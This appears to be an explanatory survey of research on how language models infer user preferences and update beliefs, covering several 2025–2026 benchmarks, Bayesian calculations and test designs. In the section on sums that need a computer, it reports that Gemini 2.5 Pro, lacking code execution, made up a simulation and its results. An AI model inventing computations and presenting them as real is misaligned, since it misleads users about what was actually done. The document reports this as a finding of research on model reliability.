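No one appears to have published a run of CalConflictBench on a model from late 2026. The nearest test of current models is *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), by a different group, at the National University of Singapore. It tested eleven models on text games with hidden rules, including one about a person's tastes.

In that game, Poisoner, an agent must choose dishes that a king will accept. An episode has three banquets, each with a new menu of eight dishes, and the agent finds out only whether the king accepts the dish it served. His taste never changes. A dish must be spicy, meaty, fragrant, soft and not sweet, while sourness, saltiness and temperature don't matter. Every menu includes a dish that meets all five conditions and a decoy that meets four. After five episodes, an agent has seen at most 15 reactions.

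Ten of the eleven models scored higher in the last two episodes than in the first two when they ran in OpenCode, a program that lets a model use files and run code. On a scale of 0 to 100, Claude Opus 5.5 gained 45 points and GPT-6 Astra gained 33. These are averages of only three runs, which varied widely, with standard deviations of 26 and 44 points. Only GPT-5 Mini, a 2025 model related to the GPT-5 and GPT-5-nano in the calendar test, did not improve. In one run, it served the first dish on the menu at all three banquets in three separate episodes, even though the king had rejected some of the dishes listed first.

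Unlike the calendar test, the game included a control in which the agent had no record of earlier episodes. In that control, Claude Opus 5 scored 16.5 points lower at the end than at the start. With the complete record in its prompt, it scored 28 points higher. GPT-5 Mini gained 33 points with the complete record, but with a standard deviation of 29. So at least one strong 2026 model can learn a fixed taste from a history in its prompt, and perhaps a 2025 model can too. The king is easier to learn than an office worker because a single exact rule governs everything he does, but harder because general knowledge gives no hint of what he likes and the agent gets only partial feedback.

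Results on more realistic tasks are less encouraging. In *AdaptArena*, Shin, Lù and colleagues (2026) gave web agents incomplete instructions, such as a request for a travel time that didn't name the means of transport, along with records of the user's earlier browsing. Gemini 3 Pro completed 7.7% of the tasks without the records, 15.6% with them, and 82.9% when told the relevant preference. Two people who looked through a sample of the raw records identified the preference in 86% of cases, so the information was there. But a small model, GPT-5-nano, inferred the preferences for every agent, using only two retrieved records. The low scores therefore reflect this setup at least as much as the larger models' abilities.

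Results on professional work are similar, though such work tests skills more than preferences. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) found that feedback and revision increased completed work by a median of 5.3 percentage points across 17 combinations of frontier models and agent programs.

### A more decisive test

A better experiment would keep the clash the same and change the history. With James Carter's five events, for example, one version of the prompt would show the past decisions of a student who puts milestones first, and the other would show those of a student who always follows the head of the lab. The right answer would be the calibration in the first version and the planning meeting in the second. A model that doesn't use the history would give the same answer both times, so it could be right at most once, however good its general assumptions about offices are. The designers would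 have to assign preferences independently of roles for this to work.

The test should also measure learning directly at several points, such as after 0, 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 past decisions, with the agent given its full history each time. In *Agent Plasticity*, Singh, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026) did something similar with agents that play chess and other games. They kept the models' weights fixed, let the agents revise their own notes and tools after each batch of training games, and scored every version on separate games whose results the agents never saw. In a preference test, using the same set of separate clashes at every point would keep the difficulty constant.

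The results then need reference points. AdaptArena has a score without history and a score with the preference supplied, and an ideal learner would add the best achievable score for each amount of evidence. If E(n) is the model's error after n past decisions, the share of the possible improvement that it achieved is

S(n) = [E(0) − E(n)] / [E(0) − E_ideal(n)]

Suppose a model's error falls from 0.40 to 0.34 after 20 decisions. If the ideal learner reaches 0.10, the model has achieved 20% of the possible improvement. If the ideal learner reaches only 0.30, the model has achieved 60%. The Error Reduction Rate is 0.15 in both cases.

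Detecting smaller changes in the error rate would take a larger sample. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a formula for calculating in advance how small a difference an evaluation can detect. By the standard calculation for independent decisions, the calendar test had an 80% chance of detecting a change between quarters only if the error rate moved by about 12 percentage points. Detecting a five-point drop would take roughly 1,400 decisions per condition with different clashes in each. With the same clashes in both, about 620 would be enough, assuming the history changes whether the model is right in one clash out of five. The decisions should come from many users, because extra decisions from the same ten people add less information.

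To support a claim that models do not learn, the researchers would need to state beforehand what gain they would regard as negligible, perhaps two points, and then show that the whole confidence interval lies below it. Failing to find an improvement is not enough. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* uses limits of this kind. It also compares two samples from the same model, where the true difference is zero, and includes cases with a known effect. For preference learning, a suitable case would be a prompt that states the user's principles outright. If a model's error stayed high even then, the problem would be in how it judges the clash, and a flat learning curve would reveal little about its ability to infer preferences.

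## Updating a belief about the user after each choice

After each choice, an agent has to revise its belief about the user, but the calendar test did not measure that belief separately. Qiu and colleagues measured it in their flight recommendation task by asking the models to state it.

### The flight task

Each flight has a departure time, a duration, a number of stops and a price. A simulated user gives each feature a weight of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1, where −1 means a strong preference for low values and 1 a strong preference for high ones. Excluding the user who is indifferent to every feature, there are 5⁴ − 1 = 624 possible users. The user always picks the flight with the highest weighted sum, so the choices contain no noise.

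In each of five rounds, the assistant saw three flights and recommended one, and the user then revealed which flight they wanted. After every round, the researchers tested the assistant on 100 new sets of three flights. They gave it no feedback on these sets and did not keep the test in the conversation. With 624 users and three runs for each, there were about 187,000 scored recommendations per round, so sampling error is a much smaller problem than in the calendar test.

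The ideal learner starts by treating all 624 possible users as equally likely, and after each choice it rules out those who would have chosen differently. Suppose, to simplify, that only price and duration matter, which leaves 24 possible users. Both features run from 0 to 1. The first round offers a cheap, long flight (price 0, duration 1), an expensive, short one (price 1, duration 0) and a compromise (0.4 on both). If the user takes the cheap, long flight, 12 of the 24 remain possible, including those for whom it ties for best. Seven of the 12 like low prices and nine like long flights, so the learner can't yet tell what attracted the user. A later choice between two flights that differ only in price would help a lot.

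In this task, users who want long flights are as common as users who want short ones. General knowledge, which would lead most people to guess that this user wanted to save money, therefore doesn't help on average, although it does in the calendar test. An assistant that learns nothing should score about 33%, the same as guessing.

### Accuracy after one round and after five

The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and none was a reasoning model. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 Mini were among the strongest available when Qiu and colleagues ran the study, but are now far behind the best systems. The last column shows the fall in error divided by the error after round 1, a calculation similar to the Error Reduction Rate for quarters of a trajectory.

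| Assistant | Correct after round 1 | Correct after round 5 | Relative fall in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal learner | 58% | 81% | 0.55 |
| Llama 3 70B | 45% | 58% | 0.24 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 51% | 0.11 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 42% | 49% | 0.12 |
| People | 39% | 47% | 0.13 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40% | 42% | 0.03 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 37% | 40% | 0.05 |
| Llama 3 8B | 36% | 38% | 0.03 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 37% | 0.00 |
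| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 37% | 0.00 |

Much of the shortfall was already present after a single choice. One choice takes the ideal learner from 33% to 58%, but Gemma 2 9B reached only 37% and stayed there. Qiu and colleagues conclude that most models level off after the first round. Llama 3 70B is an exception. It gained 13 points, but it needed five choices to reach the level the ideal learner reached after one.

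The row for people comes from 720 participants, who played the assistant for 48 of the simulated users. They improved more than most of the models but finished below Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B. People, like the language models, fell short of the ideal learner, so the task is evidently hard to do in one's head.

### Knowing the preferences and using them

Qiu and colleagues then used Gemma 2 9B to look for simpler explanations of the poor results. They gave each variant of the test two scores, one for the model's own recommendations and one for flights picked by a program. To get the program's picks, they asked the model to rate the user's preference on each feature from 1 to 5, and the program chose the flight that best fitted those ratings.

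| Variant of the test (Gemma 2 9B, final round) | Model recommends | Program recommends from the model's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Original test | 37% | 48% |
| Earlier rounds show only correct recommendations | 36% | 39% |
| Instruction to think step by step | 39% | 46% |
| Model's own stated beliefs added to the prompt | 38% | 53% |
| Features given as plain numbers | 36% | 39% |
| 30 rounds instead of five | 37% | 43% |
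| Ideal learner's belief added to the prompt | 38% | 62% |
| Version without instruction training | 36% | 36% |

None of these changes raised the accuracy of the model's own recommendations above 39%. Using 30 rounds should have helped if the model was learning slowly, and plain numbers should have helped if it struggled to read times and prices written as text. Gemma 2 9B also did no better when the user's choices revealed more about their preferences. The step-by-step result is weak evidence about today's reasoning modes, because telling a model to reason in a prompt is different from training it to reason at length.

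Gemma 2 9B recommended the right flight only 38% of the time even when the prompt included the ideal learner's belief and the model no longer had to infer anything. The program, working from the model's ratings, reached only 62%, well below the ideal learner's 81%, so the model had lost information just by restating the belief. Its flat results therefore reflect trouble both forming a belief and using it.

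For the stronger models, inference seems to have been the bigger problem. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 51% with its own recommendations and 57% when the program chose, and GPT-4.1 Mini scored 42% and 50%. Letting the program choose closed six points of Gemini's 30-point gap with the ideal learner, leaving 24 points to be explained by poor stated beliefs. This split is approximate because a model may not base its recommendations on the beliefs it states; Gemini's choices matched the program's only 53% of the time.

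*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap between inference and use. It tested seven Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, none with a reasoning mode. The models received the average film ratings of four types of user, then saw 50 ratings from a new user, one at a time. They had to identify the new user's type and predict a rating for another film. Labels replaced the titles and genres, so the models could not draw on what they knew about films.

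The researchers compared each answer with an ideal learner's using the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. On their scale, 0 means a perfect match and 100 means no overlap.

| Model | Distance from ideal, user's type | Distance from ideal, predicted rating |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 61 | 28 |
| Llama 8B | 62 | 40 |
| Llama 70B | 45 | 53 |
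| Qwen 3B | 61 | 37 |
| Qwen 7B | 56 | 50 |
| Qwen 14B | 51 | 57 |
| Qwen 32B | 47 | 66 |

The largest models were better at identifying the user's type, but their predicted ratings were further from the ideal learner's. The rating column overstates this problem because the ideal learner knew how widely each type's ratings varied, while the models knew only the averages, and the measure heavily penalizes a confident guess at a single rating. The average error in stars, a simpler measure, generally fell or levelled off as ratings came in. Telling a model which type it had judged most likely improved some predictions further, though modestly and unevenly. So some models had information about the user that they did not fully use until the prompt stated it.

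### Exact updating with a reasoning mode

In these experiments, the models had to answer with little or no written reasoning. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested what changes when a model can reason before answering. They compared five models with reasoning off, then turned it on for the three that had a reasoning mode (two Gemma 4 models and Qwen 3.6).

Their main test, ProteinWorld, isolates the belief update, though it doesn't involve users. A program invents eight proteins with fictional names and gives each one a distribution of typical values for each of eight attributes. The model's prompt contains these distributions, a prior over the proteins, and the results of the experiments so far. The model must state how likely an unknown sample is to be each protein, then choose the next of up to six experiments. The researchers ran 40 of these games in five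 invented worlds.

They measured the error in the model's belief with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Write p(h) for the exact posterior probability of hypothesis h and q(h) for the model's. Then

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(h) × ln[p(h) / q(h)]

where the sum runs over all hypotheses. In words, it is the average log ratio between the right probability and the model's, with each hypothesis weighted by its right probability. It is zero if the two distributions match and becomes very large if the model rules out something that the evidence still supports. (To avoid dividing by zero, Filbry and colleagues treat a stated probability of zero as one in a million.)

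They also give a smaller example with four proteins, all equally likely at first. An experiment measures one attribute at −1.47. The likelihood (probability density) of this result is 0.354 if the protein is Xylocorein, 0.012 if it is Nebulase and practically zero for the other two. Bayes' rule gives Xylocorein a posterior probability of 0.354/(0.354 + 0.012) = 0.967 and Nebulase 0.033.

Without its reasoning mode, Gemma 4 31B put these probabilities at 0.643 and 0.357. It had the right favourite and rightly dismissed two proteins, but it treated the result as 1.8 times as likely under Xylocorein as under Nebulase, when the true ratio is 29. The KL divergence is

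0.967 × ln(0.967/0.643) + 0.033 × ln(0.033/0.357) = 0.32

With reasoning on, the model wrote out the formula, worked through each protein, and arrived at 0.967 and 0.033, a divergence of zero.

The full test showed the same pattern: without reasoning, all five models were far from the exact posterior after only a few experiments. They ended up giving the true protein a probability at least 30 percentage points lower than an ideal learner choosing its own experiments did. With reasoning, their divergence from the posterior was close to zero however many results the prompt contained, and Gemma 4 31B identified proteins as well as the ideal learner did. The remaining errors were mostly arithmetic slips or answers cut off at the length limit. The models also spent thousands of extra tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes) rechecking correct results, which would be expensive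 in an agent that updates its beliefs all day.

The other test was the game of 20 Questions, with 40 target animals. The model generates the possible animals itself, along with yes-or-no questions, and rates how well each animal fits all the answers so far. Since no outside source gives the right probabilities, Filbry and colleagues had the model estimate how likely each single answer would be for each animal, then combined these estimates by Bayes' rule. The test therefore measures whether the model's overall ratings agree with its own estimates for single answers. If a model wrongly treats wolverines as egg-laying, the error affects both sides of the comparison, so the test does not detect it.

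Without reasoning, the models also failed this test, and the weaker ones ended up assigning almost no probability to the right animal. Reasoning sharply reduced the divergence for all three models that had the option, and Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) compares this kind of consistency in language models and people. In that study, two language models stated posteriors lower than their own priors and likelihoods implied, but their errors were much smaller than people's.

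### Sums that need a computer

A harder version of ProteinWorld makes the attributes depend on one another and adds noise to the experiments. To find the likelihood of a result, the learner must average over every combination of hidden attributes, and no formula gives the answer. The usual solution is Monte Carlo simulation, in which a program draws many random cases and measures how well they fit the result.

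Gemini 2.5 Pro set this problem up correctly and identified the need for a simulation. It could not run one, so it made up a simulation and its results. When Filbry and colleagues told it not to simulate, it used rough approximations and ruled out two proteins that were still quite likely. With access to Python, it wrote and ran a correct simulation. The table gives its answers for an example with four proteins and two experimental results. The bottom row applies the KL formula to these published probabilities.

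| Protein | Exact posterior (by simulation) | Reasoning only | Reasoning, told not to simulate | Reasoning and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 0.360 | 0.102 | 0.546 | 0.372 |
| Glycorectin | 0.216 | 0.008 | 0.454 | 0.214 |
| Luminase | 0.162 | 0.043 | 0.000 | 0.148 |
| Somatoplexin | 0.261 | 0.847 | 0.000 | 0.266 |
| KL divergence | 0 | 1.07 | 4.9 | about 0.001 |

The model's program drew a million samples per protein, while the researchers' reference used only 30,000, so some of the remaining difference may be error in the reference. The two zeros in the fourth column are the most serious mistake, because no later evidence can raise a probability of zero. Code execution also let Gemini 2.5 Pro match the ideal learner at identifying proteins in the full test.

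An assistant may have to do the same kind of calculation. With 624 possible users and no noise, it only has to check which users on the list fit the choices so far. If the preference weights are continuous and choices follow the logit formula, the posterior generally has no closed form, so the assistant would need either code or a good approximation.

### Conflicting answers in separate conversations

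Filbry and colleagues also checked whether a model's probabilities are consistent with one another. They asked three models about future events in 30 scenarios. Some scenarios paired a question with its opposite, so the two probabilities must add up to 1. Others asked the same question in different words. The rest raised a threshold step by step, which should never make an event more likely.

When each question had its own conversation, the models broke these rules in more than half of the cases for almost every combination of model and rule. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, gave a 35% chance that China would blockade or quarantine Taiwan before September 2026 and an 88% chance that it would not. Someone who bet on both outcomes at those prices would pay 1.23 for a certain return of 1, a guaranteed loss that philosophers call a Dutch book.

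When the questions came one after another in a single conversation, violations fell to 10% of scenarios for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one in 30 for Gemma 4 31B, partly because a model that can see its earlier answer of 35% only has to subtract it from 100%. The test is strict, since any difference counts as a violation and the models' answers involve some randomness. But a discrepancy of 23 percentage points is big enough to change a decision.

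In the calendar test, where every decision was a separate prompt, a model might have concluded in one round that James Carter put milestones before routine, and in the next that he put his own degree first, from nearly the same evidence. Such inconsistency could have added errors, although Li and colleagues did not ask the models for their beliefs. It cannot explain the flat results in the flight task, where all five rounds took place in one conversation. Filbry and colleagues recommend that agents carry an explicit record of their beliefs from one conversation to the next.

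### Calculating an update and forming hypotheses

The near-perfect results in ProteinWorld are consistent with the flat error rates in the calendar test, which also included reasoning models, because the two tests require different things. The ProteinWorld prompt contains every hypothesis, prior and distribution that Bayes' rule requires, so the model only has to do the calculation. A calendar assistant has to come up with the hypotheses itself, for example that Carter puts milestones before routine, and estimate how reliably someone with that principle would choose the calibration. It also has to recognize from a meeting's description that a milestone is at stake.

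The table orders the tests roughly by how much of this the researchers supplied.

| Test | Source of the hypotheses and likelihoods | Without reasoning mode | With reasoning mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProteinWorld | Both in the prompt | Large errors | Near-exact; harder version needs code |
| Film ratings | Four user types in the prompt, with average ratings | Larger models identify types better but use them unreliably | Not tested |
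| 20 Questions | Model's general knowledge of animals | Large errors | Much better; best model mostly consistent for up to ten questions |
| Flights | Model's own, from four visible features | Gains of 0 to 13 points over five rounds | Not tested |
| Calendar | Model's own, from descriptions of meetings | Error Reduction Rate of 0.07 (Qwen3-30B) | Error Reduction Rate of 0.16 (Qwen3-30B-Think) |

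Without reasoning, models failed even when they had all the numbers, so poor calculation could partly explain the flat results in the flight task. With reasoning, poor calculation is no longer a convincing explanation for failures on simple problems. The models in the calendar task were older than Gemma 4 and had their own weaknesses, but their modest improvement is what we would expect if the remaining difficulty were forming good hypotheses.

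An assistant that lacks the right hypothesis can grow very confident in a wrong one. Suppose it considers only two rules for Carter, "most urgent first" and "most senior first", and uses the probabilities from the four-type example, so that each choice that fits only one rule multiplies the odds in that rule's favour by 16. Carter actually follows a third rule, which agrees with urgency in 12 of the first 20 clashes and with seniority in the other eight. Urgency has then fit four more choices than seniority, so the odds in its favour are 16⁴ to 1, or about 65,000 to 1. The assistant is now almost certain of a rule that fails in 40% of clashes, and if the pattern continues, it will keep making errors at that rate even though it applied Bayes' rule correctly every time.

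Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, found evidence that models' hypotheses and likelihoods are often wrong. They compared several ways for a model to take in evidence, measuring how far each deviated from a Bayesian update (the "information processing gap"). Some methods were nearly Bayesian, while others seemed to follow a learned rule of thumb, which often led to better results on the task than exact Bayesian calculation. With correct probabilities, exact calculation would have done at least as well on average, so the researchers conclude that the models' probabilities are faulty. Handing the calculation to an outside program could therefore make an assistant worse if the program starts from the model's own faulty estimates.

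Research on coin flips also suggests that a model's starting belief matters, although the results are mixed. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025) concluded that models broadly follow Bayes' rule when predicting a biased coin, and that most deviations come from poor priors. But in a similar test, Samanta and colleagues found that small models updated too little on the evidence and large ones often updated too much.

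Models can sometimes supply good hypotheses themselves. In another comparison by Filbry and colleagues, reasoning models played 20 Questions with only an instruction to list possible animals and pick the most informative question. They did as well as when an outside program kept the list and did the calculations. Several 2026 models also improved at the game about the king's food without a list of possible tastes. But an office worker's priorities are not in the training data, unlike facts about animals, and they are more complicated than the king's rule.

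More reasoning may not be enough to close this gap. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026), Marzoev and colleagues asked six leading models for priors on numerical quantities. The answers were often inaccurate and overconfident, and raising the reasoning effort made little difference.

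## Built-in assumptions that outweigh the user's choices

A model that must form its own hypotheses about a user starts from general ideas about what sensible people do. Li and colleagues describe a clash between a doctor's appointment and a "SEV2" meeting, which deals with a medium-severity incident. GPT-5 matched the reference answer by ranking the appointment higher, on the grounds that medical visits are time-sensitive and hard to move. Qwen3-32B ranked the meeting higher, on the grounds that the user's absence could delay the response and affect customers, whereas a medical visit is "generally reschedulable".

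Li and colleagues attribute the mistake to two biases. Qwen3-32B treated an incident as an almost absolute obligation, and it ignored the drawbacks of moving a medical visit, such as waiting times and cancellation fees. They also say it failed to model the particular person. But the reasons they report from GPT-5 are just as general. They would apply to almost anyone with a doctor's appointment and would be wrong for a user who leads the incident team and has already moved three check-ups this year to attend such meetings. The two models had different defaults, and GPT-5's happened to fit this user. Li and colleagues don't report what the user's history contained or how often such mistakes occurred.

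These defaults worked well for most models in the first scheduling conflicts of the calendar test. They become a problem when the user's later choices don't change them.

### A language model's guess as a prior

Arcanjo and colleagues tested how good such defaults are for real people, and what happens as those people's choices come in. They used seven datasets of human choices about travel, cars, beer and credit cards, and set aside 100 people from each as test users. Six datasets come from surveys in which people picked among described options, and the seventh records real trips in London.

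The method uses a language model only for the starting guess. The model gets a description of the choice and a short profile, for example of a woman aged 39 to 54 who commutes by second-class rail in Switzerland. It then estimates her trade-offs in familiar units, such as how many francs she would pay to save an hour of travel. A program converts these estimates into preference weights for the logit model. If the estimate is 30 francs an hour, a minute is worth half a franc, so the weight on a minute of travel is half the weight on a franc of cost. These weights become the centre of a normal prior, with the same width for every weight, and a Bayesian learner updates this prior after each choice.

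In the comparison condition, the same language model, Qwen3-32B, did everything itself. It was a compressed version with its reasoning mode off. Its prompt contained the same profile and past choices, and it gave a probability for each option in three choices that the researchers had held back.

The table gives the percentage of held-back choices that each method predicted correctly. The uninformed prior is as wide as the language model's prior but is centred on zero, so it favours no attribute. The last column compares in-context learning with the Bayesian learner as the number of choices grew.

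| Choices | Uninformed prior, no choices seen | Model's prior, no choices seen | In-context prediction, no choices seen | Model's prior with Bayesian updates | In-context learning over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss intercity travel | 26% | 63% | 57% | 72% after 6 | Fell further behind |
| London trips | 22% | 62% | 44% | 81% after 3 | Similar pace, lower start |
| New cars, US | 34% | 52% | 48% | 68% after 12 | Fell further behind |
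| New cars, China | 36% | 44% | 42% | 54% after 12 | Fell further behind |
| Electric or gasoline car, US | 49% | 54% | 49% | 73% after 3 | Similar pace, lower start |
| Beer, US | 35% | 48% | 48% | 74% after 5 | Fell further behind |
| Credit cards | 51% | 63% | 56% | 71% after 11 | Similar pace, lower start |

Before the first choice, the model's general knowledge gave it an advantage of 5 to 40 percentage points over the uninformed prior, but this advantage was often brief. For London trips, electric cars and beer, a learner that started with no assumptions about people's tastes caught up in accuracy after a single choice. Surveys were also a better source of starting assumptions. On every dataset except beer, a statistical model fitted to about six other people's choices matched the accuracy of the language model's prior.

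Most of this knowledge was about the task rather than the person. Adding the profile improved the prior's accuracy for Swiss travel, London trips and beer, but lowered it by 3 points for credit cards, where the profile gave only age, gender and income. It made no significant difference for the car datasets or electric cars.

In-context learning was never significantly more accurate than the Bayesian learner. It fell up to 17 points behind on the four datasets where the gap widened. Beer is the clearest case of the four because both methods started at 48%, so the later gap can't be due to a worse first guess.

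However, these results also count against the claim that language models never learn from choices. On the other three datasets, in-context learning improved about as fast as the Bayesian learner. For London trips, a similar pace means a gain of nearly 20 points after three trips. The model must have learned something about beer too, because in-context learning was never more than 18 points behind the Bayesian learner on any dataset, which puts it at 55% or higher on beer after five choices.

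The comparison tests more than updating, because the Bayesian learner also had a ready-made list of attributes and a formula that combined them. The language model had to infer which features of a beer mattered. It was also fairly small and could not reason at length, and Filbry and colleagues found that reasoning greatly improves belief updates. A current frontier model might do better on the same data.

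### How firmly the model holds its guess

If a wrong starting belief leaves room for doubt, as in the four-type example, it delays learning but doesn't prevent it. The width of the prior determines how much room it leaves, and Arcanjo and colleagues' language model did badly in this respect.

They asked it for a plausible range for each quantity as well as a best guess, and used the ranges to set the width of the prior. They also tried asking for eight separate estimates per person and setting the width from their spread. The table shows results for the Swiss travellers. Each probability is the geometric mean of the probabilities the learner gave to the options the travellers actually chose, computed from the published log-loss.

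| Width of the prior | Correct, no choices seen | Correct, after six | Probability of actual choice, no choices seen | Probability of actual choice, after six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's stated ranges | 66.5% | 70.1% | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| Stated ranges × 4 | 65.7% | 72.9% | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Stated ranges × 16 | 54.7% | 72.8% | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Spread of eight estimates | 70.1% | 72.1% | 0.44 | 0.47 |
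| Fixed width chosen by the researchers | 62.5% | 72.4% | 0.43 | 0.54 |

The prior with the stated ranges did well at the start and then hardly changed. Six choices raised the typical probability by only 0.02, compared with 0.11 for the prior with the fixed width. Arcanjo and colleagues had to widen the ranges about 16-fold before the prior learned as fast as the fixed-width one. The eight estimates had a similar problem, because their close agreement reflected how consistently the model answers a question, not how much travellers differ.

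The percentages of correct predictions differ much less after six choices, probably because the model's general guess suits most Swiss travellers. The average can hide a large effect on the few unusual travellers, for whom learning matters most.

A simple calculation shows how strong the effect of a narrow prior can be. Let θ be the weight a user gives to personal appointments over work incidents, positive if appointments come first. The assistant's prior for θ is normal, with mean m and standard deviation τ. Suppose each observation of the user gives a noisy reading of θ with a variance of 1, and n readings average x. The mean of the posterior is then

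w × x + (1 − w) × m, where w = n / (n + 1/τ²)

so w is the share of the weight that goes to the data. If the prior's variance is 1, ten observations get 10/11, or 91%. If the standard deviation is 16 times too small, 1/τ² is 256 and the same ten observations get 10/266, or about 4%.

If both assistants start by assuming that incidents come first (m = −1), but the user's behaviour points equally far the other way (x = +1), their estimates differ sharply after ten observations. The first assistant's estimate is +0.82, so it puts the appointment first. The second assistant's estimate is −0.92, so it still sends the user to the meeting. It would need more than 256 observations before its estimate turned positive. The 20 past decisions in the calendar test's prompts would get only 7% of the weight in that estimate.

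This calculation illustrates a possible cause of flat error rates, but it does not measure what happens inside a language model, which may not represent a user's preferences as a normal distribution. The factor of 16 comes from ranges that one model stated for one dataset, and that model's uncertainty may be quite different when it predicts choices directly.

It would also be hard to tell a narrow prior from weak updating by looking at a model's choices. An assistant that has the right prior but treats each observation as 256 times noisier than it is would also give ten observations about 4% of the weight, and its estimates would match the narrow-prior assistant's at every stage. A developer could correct the narrow prior by making the assistant less certain at the start, but the second assistant needs to learn how much a choice reveals.

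The shape of the prior matters as well as its width. A prior fitted to survey data captures which preferences vary most from person to person and which go together, so one choice can inform several weights. When Arcanjo and colleagues kept the language model's guess but took the spread from the survey-based prior, accuracy before any choices changed by at most 2 points. But accuracy after 11 credit-card choices was 77.5% instead of 70.9%, and after five beer choices it was 78.4% instead of 73.6%. Fast learning therefore requires information about how people differ as well as a good guess about the average person.

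### When the agent is told what the user prefers

In *VitaBench 2.0*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) stated the user's preferences outright to agents that order food, find local services and book travel. If the only problem were that choices fail to shift the model's assumptions, this should largely solve it.

The benchmark has 56 invented users with more than 2,000 preferences between them. One is a teacher in Leshan, China, who likes her drinks half-sugar and without ice, prefers hotel rooms with windows and won't pay extra for luxury brands. In the standard condition, the agent has to infer such preferences from past conversations and from records of orders, searches and reviews, many of which are irrelevant. This makes the benchmark a test of long histories, but the condition with stated preferences is more relevant here. A separate language model, GPT-4.1, simulates the user and judges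 whether the agent completed the task.

Every agent attempted each task four times. With the entire history in its prompt, the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded in 50% of attempts. It succeeded in all four attempts on 34% of tasks and in at least one on 66%. GPT-5 averaged 44% and GPT-4o-mini 7%. A reasoning mode raised the average of ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-2.0-pro from 43% to 47% but lowered that of Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2.6 from 38% to 29%.

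Chen and colleagues then gave the agents the user's true preferences for each task. The table below shows the results for five model families. Each standard score is the average of the published results for that family's models with the full history. The last two columns assume that the scores with stated preferences were averaged the same way.

| Model family | Standard condition | True preferences given | Gain in points | Share of failures removed |
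|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 44.1% | 52.7% | 8.6 | 15% |
| Claude | 46.0% | 51.2% | 5.2 | 10% |
| Seed | 40.0% | 49.3% | 9.3 | 15% |
| Kimi | 33.6% | 43.8% | 10.2 | 15% |
| MiniMax | 34.5% | 42.6% | 8.1 | 12% |

Knowing the preferences removed only 10 to 15% of the failures. These agents had more trouble turning the user's preferences into the right order or booking than inferring them.

Agents seem to fail partly because they favour generally sensible choices. Chen and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 sort the errors of two DeepSeek models, and most of the errors involved preferences. The agents often picked popular or highly rated items when the user's past behaviour pointed to something else. Choosing by rating is reasonable for a stranger, much like Qwen3-32B's assumption that incidents come first, but a high rating is little help in predicting what the teacher in Leshan would like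 to drink.

Other causes contributed to the low scores. Some tasks require the agent to ask a question before it acts. For example, one user drinks high-caffeine coffee in the morning and low-caffeine coffee in the afternoon, and requests a coffee before a meeting without giving the time. An agent that knows this preference will still fail unless it asks when the meeting is. The Claude models averaged only 27% on such tasks. Agents also made mistakes with the 66 tools, and GPT-4.1 may have misjudged some attempts. It is unclear how far 50% is below the achievable level without a score from a competent person given the same list of preferences.

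Stating a preference can be enough for a capable model on a suitable task, as it mostly was for Gemini 3 Pro in AdaptArena. VitaBench 2.0 shows that stating it is often not enough when the agent must also search, compare many items and know when to ask.

### Confident answers that resist correction

Factual and mathematical questions test more directly whether confidence makes a model harder to correct. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had five models answer such questions and gave them feedback after every wrong answer, for up to ten further attempts. The models included Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without extended reasoning. The feedback came from GPT-4.1 mini, which was given the right answer and, for some tasks, a worked solution. The feedback explained the mistake, and a filter removed the right answer from it.

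Accuracy rose quickly over the first two to four attempts and then levelled off. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, even the best models stayed 15 to 25% below the accuracy they would have reached if they had used all the sound feedback. On difficult science questions, the shortfall was 3 to 8%. In multiple-choice tests, some models kept choosing the same one or two options after being told those options were wrong. With four options, a model that never repeated an answer would have been right by the fourth attempt.

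To find out why, Jiang and colleagues measured how consistently a model answered. They sampled 50 answers to the same prompt, grouped those with the same final answer, and calculated the semantic entropy:

H = −Σ P(group) × ln P(group)

The entropy H is 0 if all 50 answers agree and 0.69 if they split evenly between two answers. The researchers then calculated the share of initially wrong answers that the model eventually corrected. This share was close to zero where entropy was lowest and rose to between 0.4 and 0.8 where entropy was high. So the models rarely abandoned answers they gave consistently, even when the feedback was good. When asked directly, they nearly always said they understood the feedback and would update their beliefs.

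This link between confidence and resistance depends on how one measures confidence. Jiang and colleagues also tried the average probability that a model gave to each token of its answer. That measure predicted whether the first answer was right, but it did not predict well how much the model would improve. The pattern with semantic entropy could also have another explanation, since a model may give the same wrong answer 50 times because the question is too hard for it or because the answer key is doubtful. In one of their examples of resistance, Llama 4 Scout insisted that the Green Revolution began with wheat. That answer is defensible, and the feedback hinted at a different cereal without naming it.

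Firmness is also easier to justify for facts than for preferences. The token probabilities confirmed that a confident answer to a factual question is more likely to be correct, so a model should give one up only on good evidence. But general knowledge cannot establish that a particular user puts incidents before medical appointments. The feedback also differs, because Jiang and colleagues' models had to find the right answer to the same question, whereas a calendar assistant sees the right answer each time and has to apply it to a new clash.

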